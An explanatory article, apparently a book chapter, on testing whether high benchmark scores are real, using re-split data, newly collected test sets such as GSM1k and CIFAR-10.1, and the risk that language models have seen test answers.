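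Test-set tuning barely changed the rankings. It swapped two pairs of neighbouring designs, whose scores without it differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, and the same design came first on every benchmark with or without it. The researchers conclude that test-set tuning is fairly harmless if everybody does it, and that people who do it should say so.

The "if" matters because the ranking can change when only one team tunes on the test set. On MRPC, RoBERTa scored 85.96% without such tuning, second to DeBERTa's 86.23%. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, it would have scored 87.13% and come first. Run-to-run noise is also a lenient standard for judging the effect of this tuning. It includes the variation from drawing a new test set each time, but teams on a leaderboard share one test set, so the noise that separates them is smaller. Tuning on the test set also never lowers a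 score, as noise can.

The experiment also used only thirty random settings, none guided by earlier scores, which is a much weaker form of reuse than a year of deliberate improvement. The researchers note that they did not measure how inflation builds up when many groups reuse one test set. Still, the results make ordinary tuning an unlikely explanation for a near-perfect score on a test of reasonable size, because a gain of 0.1 to 2.8 points can lift a system to 99% from 98% but not from 85%.

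### Rankings that hold when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who helped design the Ladder, takes a more qualified position in a 2026 book on benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Statisticians said test sets should be locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. By the statisticians' reasoning, this should have ruined the tests, yet the field made steady progress with them.

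In an essay about the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that people have focused on models' scores when a benchmark's main scientific product is their ranking. He says absolute scores don't carry over even to similar data. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell but the ranking largely held. Another group made ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

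The ranking of systems can stay the same because anything that affects them all equally cancels out. If the test photographs are unusually easy, every model scores higher, and the better one still comes out ahead. Similarly, in the hyperparameter experiments, tuning on the test set raised the scores of all eight designs by similar amounts.

This argument supports benchmarks well, but it gives little reason to take a perfect score at face value. The claim that a system has solved a category depends on its absolute score, which Hardt advises against trusting. Rankings also fail near the top of the scale, because systems with perfect scores are tied. The Kaggle results do support absolute scores, but only for new items from the same pool as the old ones.

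Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to language models, because they train on huge collections of web text, and some of these contain much more material resembling the test than others. A weaker model trained on more of this material can beat a stronger one. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. Language-model benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders.

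### Ten items, or answers in the training data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests with hundreds or thousands of items, so it doesn't cover a single category with ten. Even if nobody tuned anything, finding all ten items gives an exact lower confidence limit of only 0.69 for recall. If the suggested minimum of 10,000 items applied to each category, a category that made up 3% of the records would require a test of more than 300,000 records.

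A perfect score on a small category can still reflect real skill, but the argument for that has to be based on the task itself, as it was for the keyword search that produced the "unknown" score.

The three explanations for why test sets resist overfitting also assume that developers learn about the answers only through scores. If the answers are in the training data, having 1,000 classes or rival models that make similar mistakes no longer protects the test set. Arora and Zhang's bound fails too, because a short instruction to train on a collection of text brings in everything in that collection, including any test answers. Kaggle's contestants had no labels for the private items, but anyone can download the answers to many older benchmarks.

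As a check, the hyperparameter researchers trained each of their designs directly on the test items, and every one scored between 98.9% and 100%. Even the smallest network, with 1,285 parameters, got all of its roughly 740 test items right. On MRPC, choosing settings on the test set raised DeBERTa from 86.2% to 87.2%, while training on the answers took all eight designs above 99%. If a system scores 99% on a test of that size where comparable systems score 86%, leaked answers are a much more plausible explanation than repeated tuning.

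## Does the score hold when the same data is split differently?

The same system can score 0.99 or 0.80 depending on which items the organisers happened to put in the test set. A researcher can check for this by splitting the same data differently, retraining the system from scratch and scoring it on the new test set. This takes computing time but needs no new labels.

The new division can be random or grouped. A random one shows whether the official test set was lucky, or whether developers had tuned their systems to it, but it puts near-copies on both sides just as the old one did. To find out how much a system relies on memory, the researcher has to keep related items together:

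1. Decide what should be new to the system at test time, such as the word, the patient, the author or the template. All the items that share it form a group.
2. Assign whole groups to the training, development or test set, so that no group appears in two of them.
3. Retrain the system without reusing anything it learned from the old training set.
4. Compare its score with the same system's score on the original split.

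An overlap audit groups test items by how similar they are to the training data, but it doesn't retrain the system. Re-splitting the data to remove that overlap means retraining the system and testing it on unfamiliar items.

The right group depends on how people will use the system. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the system must diagnose new people, the data contain only 30 independent cases, and all of one person's segments belong on the same side of the split. Repeatedly splitting the data by segment would give a stable score, but that score would measure performance on people already in the training data.

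Sometimes no usable split keeps all related items on the same side. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tests an AI agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. In the original split, 72% of the test items had the same reference answer as some training item. The researchers considered grouping items by both answer and documentation topic. But if item A shares an answer with B, and B shares a topic with C, all three have to stay together, and such chains put 1,754 of the 1,833 items in one group. They therefore grouped by answer alone, so 88 of the 113 topics in the test set also appeared in the training set.

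### Inflecting words in 90 languages

The best-studied case comes from SIGMORPHON, a research community concerned with word structure and sound. *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (Vylomova, White and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which a system receives a lemma (the dictionary form of a word) and a list of grammatical features, and has to produce the inflected form, such as "walked" from "walk" and "past tense". The contest covered 90 languages. According to one team's report, *The NYU-CUBoulder Systems for SIGMORPHON 2020 Task 0 and Task 2* (2020), the teams had not seen half of these languages while designing their systems, and some had very small training sets.

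The best systems got about 90% of the forms exactly right, averaged over the languages. Many researchers concluded that the task was essentially solved, and only two systems entered the following year. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022) doubted this conclusion in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, because the organisers had split the inflected forms at random between training and test sets. A test form never appeared in training with the same features, but other forms of the same word usually did.

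They use the German noun *Kind* ("child") to illustrate the problem. Its plural is *Kinder*, and the dative plural is *Kindern*. German has several plural endings and no clear rule for choosing between them, but the *-n* of the dative plural is very regular. A system whose training data includes *Kinder* therefore only has to add an *-n*, while a system trained without any plural of *Kind* has no basis for choosing *Kindern* over *Kinden* or *Kinds*.

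Goldman and colleagues re-split the data by lemma, so that all forms of a word were in the same set, and retrained three of the four top-ranked systems and a simple network of their own. The table shows average accuracy over the 90 languages.

| System | Original split, by form | New split, by lemma |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin-02 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| CULing | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Organisers' transformer | 0.90 | 0.53 |
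| Simple network | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The average answer went from about a quarter of a letter away from the correct form to more than one letter away. The losses were largest in languages with little training data, reaching 95 points for some systems. No system lost much in languages with 40,000 or more training examples.

The new split also separated two systems that had tied at 0.90. DeepSpin-02 scored 23 points higher than the organisers' transformer on unfamiliar words. The tie is the relevant result for someone who wants to fill gaps in the inflection tables of known words, but DeepSpin-02 is far better for inflecting words that no table covers yet.

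### What else the re-split changed

Goldman and colleagues checked that the new training sets were only 3.5% smaller on average, but Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, counted lemmas instead of forms and found 29% fewer. A random split of forms puts at least one form of nearly every lemma in the training set, while a 70/10/20 split of whole lemmas keeps 30% of them out. The retrained systems had therefore seen fewer different words, which makes any new word harder and could explain part of their drop in score.

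Payne and Kodner avoided the problem by using a single training set with two kinds of test item. For each of 36 languages, they drew 7,000 training forms and 2,000 test forms. Half of the test forms came from lemmas in the training set and half from new lemmas. They did this five times per language with three systems. Average accuracy was 92.2% on seen lemmas and 80.9% on unseen ones, a drop of 11 points, compared with the 30-point drop Goldman and colleagues had found.

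The averages hide what happened to the near-perfect scores. The table shows accuracy on seen lemmas, then on unseen ones, in percent.

| Language | Transformer | CLUZH | DeepSpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 100.0 → 43.8 | 100.0 → 95.4 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Urdu | 99.5 → 42.3 | 99.5 → 97.6 | 99.5 → 98.5 |
| Persian | 99.9 → 50.9 | 99.3 → 90.0 | 99.8 → 88.4 |
| Kazakh | 98.1 → 39.4 | 97.6 → 78.3 | 98.0 → 79.1 |
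| Catalan | 98.9 → 96.2 | 98.7 → 97.0 | 98.5 → 96.4 |
| All 36 languages | 92.6 → 75.8 | 92.1 → 83.2 | 91.9 → 83.8 |

In Hindi, all three systems score 100% on familiar words. On new words, two of them still get 95% right, but the transformer gets fewer than half. The same trained version of each system produced both scores, so a smaller training set can't explain the transformer's drop. In Catalan, the transformer's near-perfect score was nearly all real skill.

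Payne and Kodner also retrained the systems on Goldman and colleagues' split by lemma for 34 languages. In Swahili, all three systems had scored 100% on the original split, but on the split by lemma the transformer fell to 43%, while CLUZH scored 99.9% and DeepSpin still scored 100%. (The headings for the two splits appear to be swapped in the table of these results, judging by the averages elsewhere in the paper.) The percentages are consistent with a test set of 980 forms, so DeepSpin's perfect score isn't based on only a few items, although many of those forms must belong to the same words.

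The missing lemmas explain only a small part of the difference between 30 points and 11. Payne and Kodner say in their abstract that these lemmas inflated the earlier figure, but they estimated the effect with a statistical model at only about 2.5 points on average and 4.9 for the transformer, the worst affected system. The choice of languages probably matters more. Payne and Kodner needed at least 10,000 forms per language, which excluded the smallest datasets, where the losses had been largest. The median language in their experiment had 1,015 lemmas in training, compared with 141 in Goldman and colleagues' data. They also replaced the simple network, the weakest of the four systems, with a stronger one. The two figures therefore measure losses under different conditions, and systems are likely to lose far more than 11 points on a language with a few hundred examples.

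A re-split should change only what the test items have in common with the training items. The number of training items has to stay the same, and so does the number of distinct groups, which is easier to overlook. Using one training set with two kinds of test item keeps both constant. A researcher who has to train twice can keep the comparison fair by, for example, removing 30% of the lemmas from the whole dataset before making the random split. The mix of easy and hard categories should also match, because moving more current and past smokers into the test set would lower any smoking classifier's score.

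### Choosing what to hold out

How far a score drops also depends on which kind of group the researcher holds out. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, tested four systems on six languages and distinguished test items with a new lemma from those with a new set of features, such as a combination of tense and person that never occurred in training. Scores fell by less than 2 points on average for new lemmas, but by 48 to 50 points for new feature sets.

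The small loss on lemmas conflicts with both of the other studies. Payne and Kodner suggest that having seen the lemma in training may help only when the features were seen too. In the earlier study's hardest splits, about half of the test items had new features, and the systems did badly on those whether or not they had seen the lemma.

The large loss on features is not always a sign of overfitting. English had the widest gap, 80 points with the larger training sets, but a system that sees no past-tense forms in training cannot infer *-ed* from the label "past tense". A person who had learnt English from the same examples would fail too. Turkish and Swahili are fairer tests because each feature largely corresponds to its own piece of the word, so a learner could assemble a new combination from known pieces. The gaps were still 52 points in Turkish and 39 in Swahili, which is better evidence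 that the systems had not learnt the rules.

Some data have no natural groups, so researchers group them by similarity. *Refnd* (2026) does this for peptides, short chains of amino acids, where the task is to predict how strongly each one acts against microbes. On random splits, a simple linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the measured values, and a neural network's had 0.66. On a split that kept similar chains together, both fell to about 0.51, so the network's lead on random splits had come from test chains that resembled its training data.

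Splitting the data differently can also reveal a lead that a random split hid. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested systems that assign product codes to short purchase descriptions, using 1.26 million records from two US states. Offices buy the same things repeatedly, so about 60% of the test descriptions in a random split were also in the training set. With that split, a program that copies the code of the most similar known description did as well as a fine-tuned language model on one state's records. When Gupta instead split the data by description, by date and by supplier, the language model led by 2.3 to 3.6 points on each of the three splits.

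Gupta also compared the benchmark with real use, which few such studies do. In a commercial product, reviewers accepted 32.4% of the system's suggestions for unfamiliar descriptions. The benchmark's two estimates for unfamiliar text were 31.9% and 34.8%, while a simple classifier had reached 56% on repeated text from one of the states. Gupta works on the product, and a reviewer accepting a code is not quite the same as the code being correct, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the grouped estimate was the one to use for planning.

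### A question-answering score that fell to zero

A more dramatic drop occurred in question answering over knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. A system has to turn a question into a formal database query. LC-QuAD, a dataset for this task, has 5,000 questions built from templates, so that many questions differ only in the names filled in. Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, sorted the test questions into three levels:

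- questions whose combination of relations and operators already occurred in training;
- questions that combine known parts in a new way;
- questions with at least one part that never occurred in training.

Only seven of the 1,000 official test questions (0.7%) were of the last kind. Jiang and Usbeck's re-split raised that share to 14% and halved the share of familiar combinations, from 43% to 21%. They then tested TeBaQA, a system that matches each question to a query template and fills in the details. Its F1 fell to 0.0, which they attribute to templates that the original training and test sets had shared.

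Shared templates probably inflated the original score, but they don't easily explain a score of exactly zero. A fifth of the new test questions still used combinations that occurred in training, and a system that had only memorised templates should have answered some of those. Jiang and Usbeck report the zero for the different levels, apparently including the one those questions belong to. They ran TeBaQA through its standard query interface, and a fault in retraining or connecting it could also produce a zero. The re-split also shrank the training set from 4,000 questions to 3,420, and they note that performance on the re-split LC-QuAD could even go up. A researcher who gets a zero should first check that the system still answers questions it was trained on.

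### Fixed, random and deliberately hard splits

Researchers disagree about which split a field should use by default. Most benchmarks have a fixed split, which lets everyone compare new results with old ones. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) object that a field can overfit to a fixed split, because researchers mostly publish systems that beat the record on its test set. They took six programs that label parts of speech in English newspaper text, each of which had claimed the best result when it came out, and retrained them on the official split and on 20 random ones.

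Most of the ranking stayed the same. The exception was the order of the Stanford tagger and LAPOS, which ranked next to each other with accuracies of 97.35% and 97.22% on the official split. That difference was statistically significant, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits. The significance threshold was stricter for the random splits, to allow for the repeated tests. On a re-annotated version of the text, the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on 14 of the 20. When top systems are a tenth of a point apart, a single split can't establish their order. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed comparing systems by cross-validation on several datasets.

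Cross-validation divides the data into parts and uses each in turn as the test set, which also helps with small categories. The smoking data contain 315 "unknown" records, and cross-validation would use all of them for testing instead of 63. Baygin and colleagues warn that although this makes a result less dependent on one split, it adds no new patients.

All six taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the official one. Gorman and Bedrick suspect this is because they divided the text by sentence. In the official split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. A random split would scatter that article's sentences across the training and test sets.

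*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) argues that random splits are too easy. The researchers compared scores from several kinds of split with scores on fresh samples of the same kind of text, across seven language tasks. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven. The researchers also tried deliberately hard splits. One tested systems only on sentences longer than any in training. Another, called adversarial, picked a random item and put its nearest neighbours in the test set, so that the test covered a region missing from training. Adversarial splits estimated performance on the fresh samples with about 60% less average squared error than random splits.

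Even so, the long-sentence splits overestimated performance on five of the seven tasks, and the adversarial splits did so on four. On others they underestimated it. In emoji prediction, the system did slightly worse than guessing on the adversarial splits but better than guessing on new tweets. A hard split can show where a system fails, but it is not necessarily as hard as real use. Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets and recommend hard splits when those are unavailable.

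Much of the dispute goes away once the intended use is clear, because the splits estimate different things.

| Split | What the score estimates | Use that it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, official | Performance on one particular test set | Comparison with published results |
| Random, repeated | Performance on more items from the same words, people or documents, and how much it varies | Completing a partly labelled collection |
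| Grouped | Performance on new words, patients or suppliers of the same kind | Serving new patients or customers |
| By date | Performance on later material, including whatever recurs | Running a system on next year's records |
| Deliberately hard | Performance on material unlike the training data, with no particular use in mind | Finding weaknesses before release |

Kodner and colleagues show why one grouped split is not enough either. Over five random versions of their hardest split, the same system's accuracy varied by about 13 points on average, compared with 4 for ordinary random splits. Accuracy depended heavily on which feature sets landed in the test set. They recommend making several splits, especially for leaderboards, though they accept that a shared task's deadline may leave time for only a few.

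Researchers can't always split the data to match the system's intended use. Grouping the smoking records by doctor would be a useful check, but without the real names later researchers probably can't tell which summaries came from the same doctor. Re-splitting also requires retraining. If a language model was already trained on the whole dataset from the web, re-splitting won't produce any unseen test items.

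## Does the score hold on newly collected test data?

Unlike a re-split, newly collected data can supply unseen items. Researchers build a second test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and run the old systems on it without retraining or retuning them.

The recipe for the test set includes the source of the items, the period they come from, the mix of categories, the instructions to annotators and the rules for discarding doubtful cases. The builders should also remove near-copies of training items, and they should finish the set before running any system on it so that the scores can't influence which items they keep.

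### Three parts of a fall

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a fall between the old and new scores into three parts. In terms of accuracy, their formula is

$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=(A_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{old}})+(P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}})+(P_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{new}})$$

$A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the measured scores on the old and new test sets. $P_{\text{old}}$ is the accuracy the system would have on an unlimited supply of items like the old ones, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the same for items like the new ones. The first bracket contains adaptive overfitting and any luck in the original draw of test items. The second is distribution shift, and the third is sampling error in the new set.

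Nobody can observe $P_{\text{old}}$ or $P_{\text{new}}$ directly, so a drop in one system's score doesn't show which part caused it, but the drops across many systems often do.

| Cause | Pattern across systems |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | Small falls and small rises, which shrink as the test sets grow |
| Adaptive overfitting | The later and more heavily tuned systems lose most |
| Distribution shift | Nearly all systems lose, including those that nobody tuned on the old test |

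Researchers therefore plot each system's new score against its old one and fit a line. If recent systems lead because the old test was reused, each point gained on it will correspond to less than a point on the new test, so the slope will be below 1. A slope of 1 or more is evidence against this, but it doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have raised every old score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

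Sampling error matters more in a shared task than in most of the studies below because the categories are so small. A system that found all 11 of 11 old records has to miss at least five of 11 new ones before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it found all 63 of 63 old records, it has to miss at least six of 63 new ones. Collecting more new records helps only up to a point, because finding all 11 old records is still compatible with a true recall as low as 0.72.

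A category singled out for its perfect score will also probably score somewhat lower on new records, since any luck behind that score won't carry over.

### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, first tried the check on CIFAR-10. Its makers had taken their 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. The researchers rebuilt the test as follows:

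1. They found the exact copy of every CIFAR-10 picture in Tiny Images, which revealed the search word behind it.
2. They listed the 25 most common search words for each of the ten classes. The most common one for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber", so a sample of ordinary airliners would have been a different test.
3. One researcher took the part of the original student annotators and chose about 9,000 candidates from the unused pictures, following the original instructions. A second researcher removed the unclear ones.
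4. They drew about 2,000 pictures with the search words in their original proportions, and removed near-copies of anything in CIFAR-10.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) introduced a new test set of 10,000 photographs, ten for each class. Recht and his colleagues took pictures from Flickr that dated from a similar period to the originals and hired crowdworkers to check them, as the original ImageNet team had done.

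Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The 2018 paper, which tested fewer models, reported a drop of 4 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the models, from strongest to weakest.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
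| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 → 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

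Sampling error can't explain falls of this size, because the 95% interval for 10,000 photographs is at most one percentage point either way. Adaptive overfitting doesn't fit the results well either. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so the later models lost less than the earlier ones.

ImageNet is a demanding case for this argument because, if reusing test data does serious damage anywhere, the damage should be visible there. Most researchers report results on its validation set, and many of them also tune on it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* gives examples of well-known training programs that keep whichever version of a model does best on the same images used for the reported results.

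### How much harder were the new pictures?

The steep slope on CIFAR-10 looks less impressive when measured by the relative increase in error rates. The best model's error rate grew by the largest factor, nearly tripling from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features method not quite doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer reconciles the two views. Give each picture a difficulty $\tau$ and each system a skill $s$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the system's accuracy is

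$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ falls by the same amount for every system. The seven CIFAR-10 models in the researchers' summary fit this closely, with drops between 0.42 and 0.47 from the oldest method to the newest. Adaptive overfitting should have made the drop larger for the top models, but it was no larger for them. They lost fewer percentage points of accuracy because the same drop in $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ is fewer points near 100%, so the smaller loss doesn't show that they were more robust.

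As a rough guide for near-perfect scores, a shift of 0.45 would take a system from 99% to 97%, or from 99.9% to 99.6%. A two-point fall from 99% is no more alarming than ResNet-110's eight-point fall, though both mean that the old score was optimistic. The researchers warn that their model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

They also showed that small choices in how a test set is built can shift scores this much. At least ten crowdworkers had looked at each candidate photograph for ImageNet and decided whether to select it as an example of its class. The researchers drew three test sets from this pool that differed in how often workers had selected the photographs.

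| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers selecting | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed all three test sets by hand to remove wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets. That is about as large as the gap between the best network they tested and the worst one newer than AlexNet.

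The experiment doesn't explain why scores fell in the main comparison, though. The first set in the table was designed to match the original, whose photographs had a selection rate of 71%, and scores on it still fell by almost 12 points. Either something other than selection rate made the new photographs harder, or the matching was less exact than it looked. The researchers' leading hypothesis is distribution shift, which seems right. Retuning the CIFAR-10 models recovered only about 0.6 points, and none of their other follow-up experiments explained the fall.

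Even if distribution shift causes the drop in scores on new test data, the drop still shows a limit in the models' ability to recognise objects. In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the hardest new pictures as on the hardest old ones, which suggests that the new pictures were harder only for the models.

### A 2003 shared task on news from 2020

The same check on a language task gave more mixed results. CoNLL-2003 was a shared task on named entity recognition, which means finding names in text and sorting them into types, in this case persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*). Researchers kept using its English test set for almost 20 years.

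That test set consists of Reuters articles, nearly all from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, collected Reuters articles from the same three days of December 2020, totalling about 46,600 words and punctuation marks to match the original length. To check that they were labelling in the original style, they mixed old articles in with the new ones. Their labels for the old articles agreed with the official ones at an F1 of 95.5. The best published system at the time scored 94.6, so systems could improve little more on the old test except by imitating the original annotators' habits.

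They then trained more than 20 systems on the original training data and tested each on both sets. They also re-split the old data once, by article, and retrained most of the systems on it. If reuse of the official test set had inflated the scores, the scores should fall on the re-split too. The table gives the change in F1 as a percentage of the old F1.

| System | On the 2020 articles | On the re-split old articles |
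|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF (2016) | −20.3% | +2.5% |
| BiLSTM-CNN (2016) | −15.1% | +1.8% |
| Flair (2018) | −5.6% | +0.8% |
| BERT-Large (2019) | −2.0% | +0.5% |
| T5-Large (2020) | −0.6% | +2.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| LUKE (2020) | +1.1% | +1.9% |

On average, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 2.7 points on the new one. Many of the later systems kept their scores on articles written 24 years after the ones they were trained on. Liu and Ritter conclude that the old test had, if anything, understated the field's progress.

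But the ranking changed on the new data, unlike the ranking of image models. T5-Large rose 11 places and Flair fell seven. Someone choosing between these systems by their old scores could easily have picked the wrong one for modern news.

The reason seems to be the age of the text that the systems learned from before they were trained to find names. Flair and ELMo, another system from 2018, first learned general patterns of English from news published up to 2011. Liu and Ritter repeated that stage with news from 2016 to 2019 and changed nothing else. ELMo's F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the old test hardly changed. This is strong evidence for the explanation because years of tuning on the old test would have affected the system's design, which stayed the same.

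Flair's loss between the old and new tests shrank from 5.6% to 2.7%, but more than half of the improvement came from a lower score on the old test. Because a loss can shrink when a system gets worse at the first test, the two scores should always appear beside it.

The re-split is also less conclusive than it looks in the table. Liu and Ritter had the computing budget for only one re-split, and they note that it may have been an easy split. It put articles about the same events in both the training and test data, which would raise scores and could hide a small amount of adaptive overfitting, but not a loss of 20%.

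### A second set of school arithmetic problems

Neither study found systems that had fitted the old test in particular, but a third study did. GSM8k is a benchmark of 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and by mid-2024 the best language models were scoring over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from language models.

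The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any where the two answers differed. A further audit and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8k left 1,205 problems.

Zhang and colleagues used three checks to show that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets. The result for at least one of them, GPT-2, is weak evidence because it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

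The table pairs models that had similar scores on the old problems.

| Model | GSM8k (old) | GSM1k (new) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 42.8% | 41.9% | 0.9 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
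| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |

(The falls come from unrounded scores. A summary on Scale AI's website gives an earlier figure of up to 13 points, but the largest fall in the final paper is 8.)

Of the 63 models, 52 scored lower on the new problems. For 17 models, the drop was too large to attribute to sampling error at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two such drops. Harder problems should also have lowered the score of the second model in each pair, so the cause must be specific to particular models. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, showed no drop.

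Leaked test questions are one possible cause, but developers can fit a model to a benchmark without them, by training on problems written to resemble it or by keeping the version that scores best on it. Zhang and colleagues suspect something like this happened with Math-Shepherd, which was trained on artificial step-by-step solutions and showed little sign of having been trained on the test questions themselves.

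Even the models whose scores fell most had real skill. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, almost as many as Llama-2-70B, which is more than 25 times its size. "Overfitted" here means that a model's score was several points too high, so assuming the model had only memorised answers would be a bigger mistake than taking its score at face value.

On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, two later models came close to a perfect score on GSM1k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.6% of the problems, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 95.7%. These scores reflect skill, since the problems were new and there were more than a thousand of them.

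The leaderboard also shows why both tests need the same scoring method. Claude 3 Opus scores 95.2% on the leaderboard but 82.4% in the paper, on the same problems. The paper's program marked an answer wrong if it wasn't in the expected format, whereas people checked the leaderboard answers by hand. Comparing a hand-checked score on old problems with an automatic score on new ones would have shown a drop of about 13 points from the scoring method alone, larger than any real drop in the study.

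### Different mixes and copied flaws

A new test set can also change an F-score because its mix of categories differs, even if each record is as easy to classify as before. Suppose a system finds every record in a category but also wrongly assigns 1% of all other records to it. If the category makes up 60% of the test set, the system's F1 for that category is 0.997. If it makes up 5%, F1 falls to 0.91 because there are more false positives for each real case.

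The smoking data show a milder version of this. "Unknown" accounts for 61% of the i2b2 test records but only 48% of the Dartmouth test notes that Palmer and colleagues collected. If the seven hand-written rules did as well on each category at Dartmouth as on the i2b2 test, their overall accuracy would still fall from 86.5% to 84.8%, because fewer records would be in the easy "Unknown" category. A comparison of two collections should therefore use recall for each category, or reweight the new records to the old mix.

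Testing on rare categories requires a lot of new data. If the vague "smoker" label were as rare as in the i2b2 test, organisers would have to collect and label about 2,200 new summaries to get 63 patients with that label.

If the score doesn't fall on new test data, that is evidence against luck, test-set reuse and memorization as explanations, provided that the builders removed near-copies of earlier examples. The system may still have learned the wrong thing, because data collected by the same method can repeat the original flaws. In the sentence-pair datasets where crowdworkers wrote contradictions by adding "not", new crowdworkers with the same instructions would probably do the same, and a system that only looks for "not" would keep its high score. Data from another source, such as a second hospital, can expose such a cue, but scores may also fall there for more ordinary reasons, such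 as different abbreviations.

Organisers can avoid having to recreate their collection process years later if they collect more items than they need at the start, divide them at random and keep one part private. A fall in scores on the private part larger than sampling error would then suggest reuse of the public part, as with the private sets in Kaggle's contests. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A reserve can also be used only a limited number of times. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to outside companies to test the closed models, and they promised to publish the full set by June 2025, so the training data of later models may include it.

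## Has the model already seen the test answers?

A team in the 2006 smoking challenge trained its system on 398 hospital records and could check by hand that none of them was in the test set. Language model developers can't do this because they train on trillions of words, many of them from the web. Researchers post public benchmarks on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, quote items in papers and argue about the answers in forums. Any of these pages can end up in the training data without anybody meaning to cheat, so a model may have seen the answers to any public benchmark.

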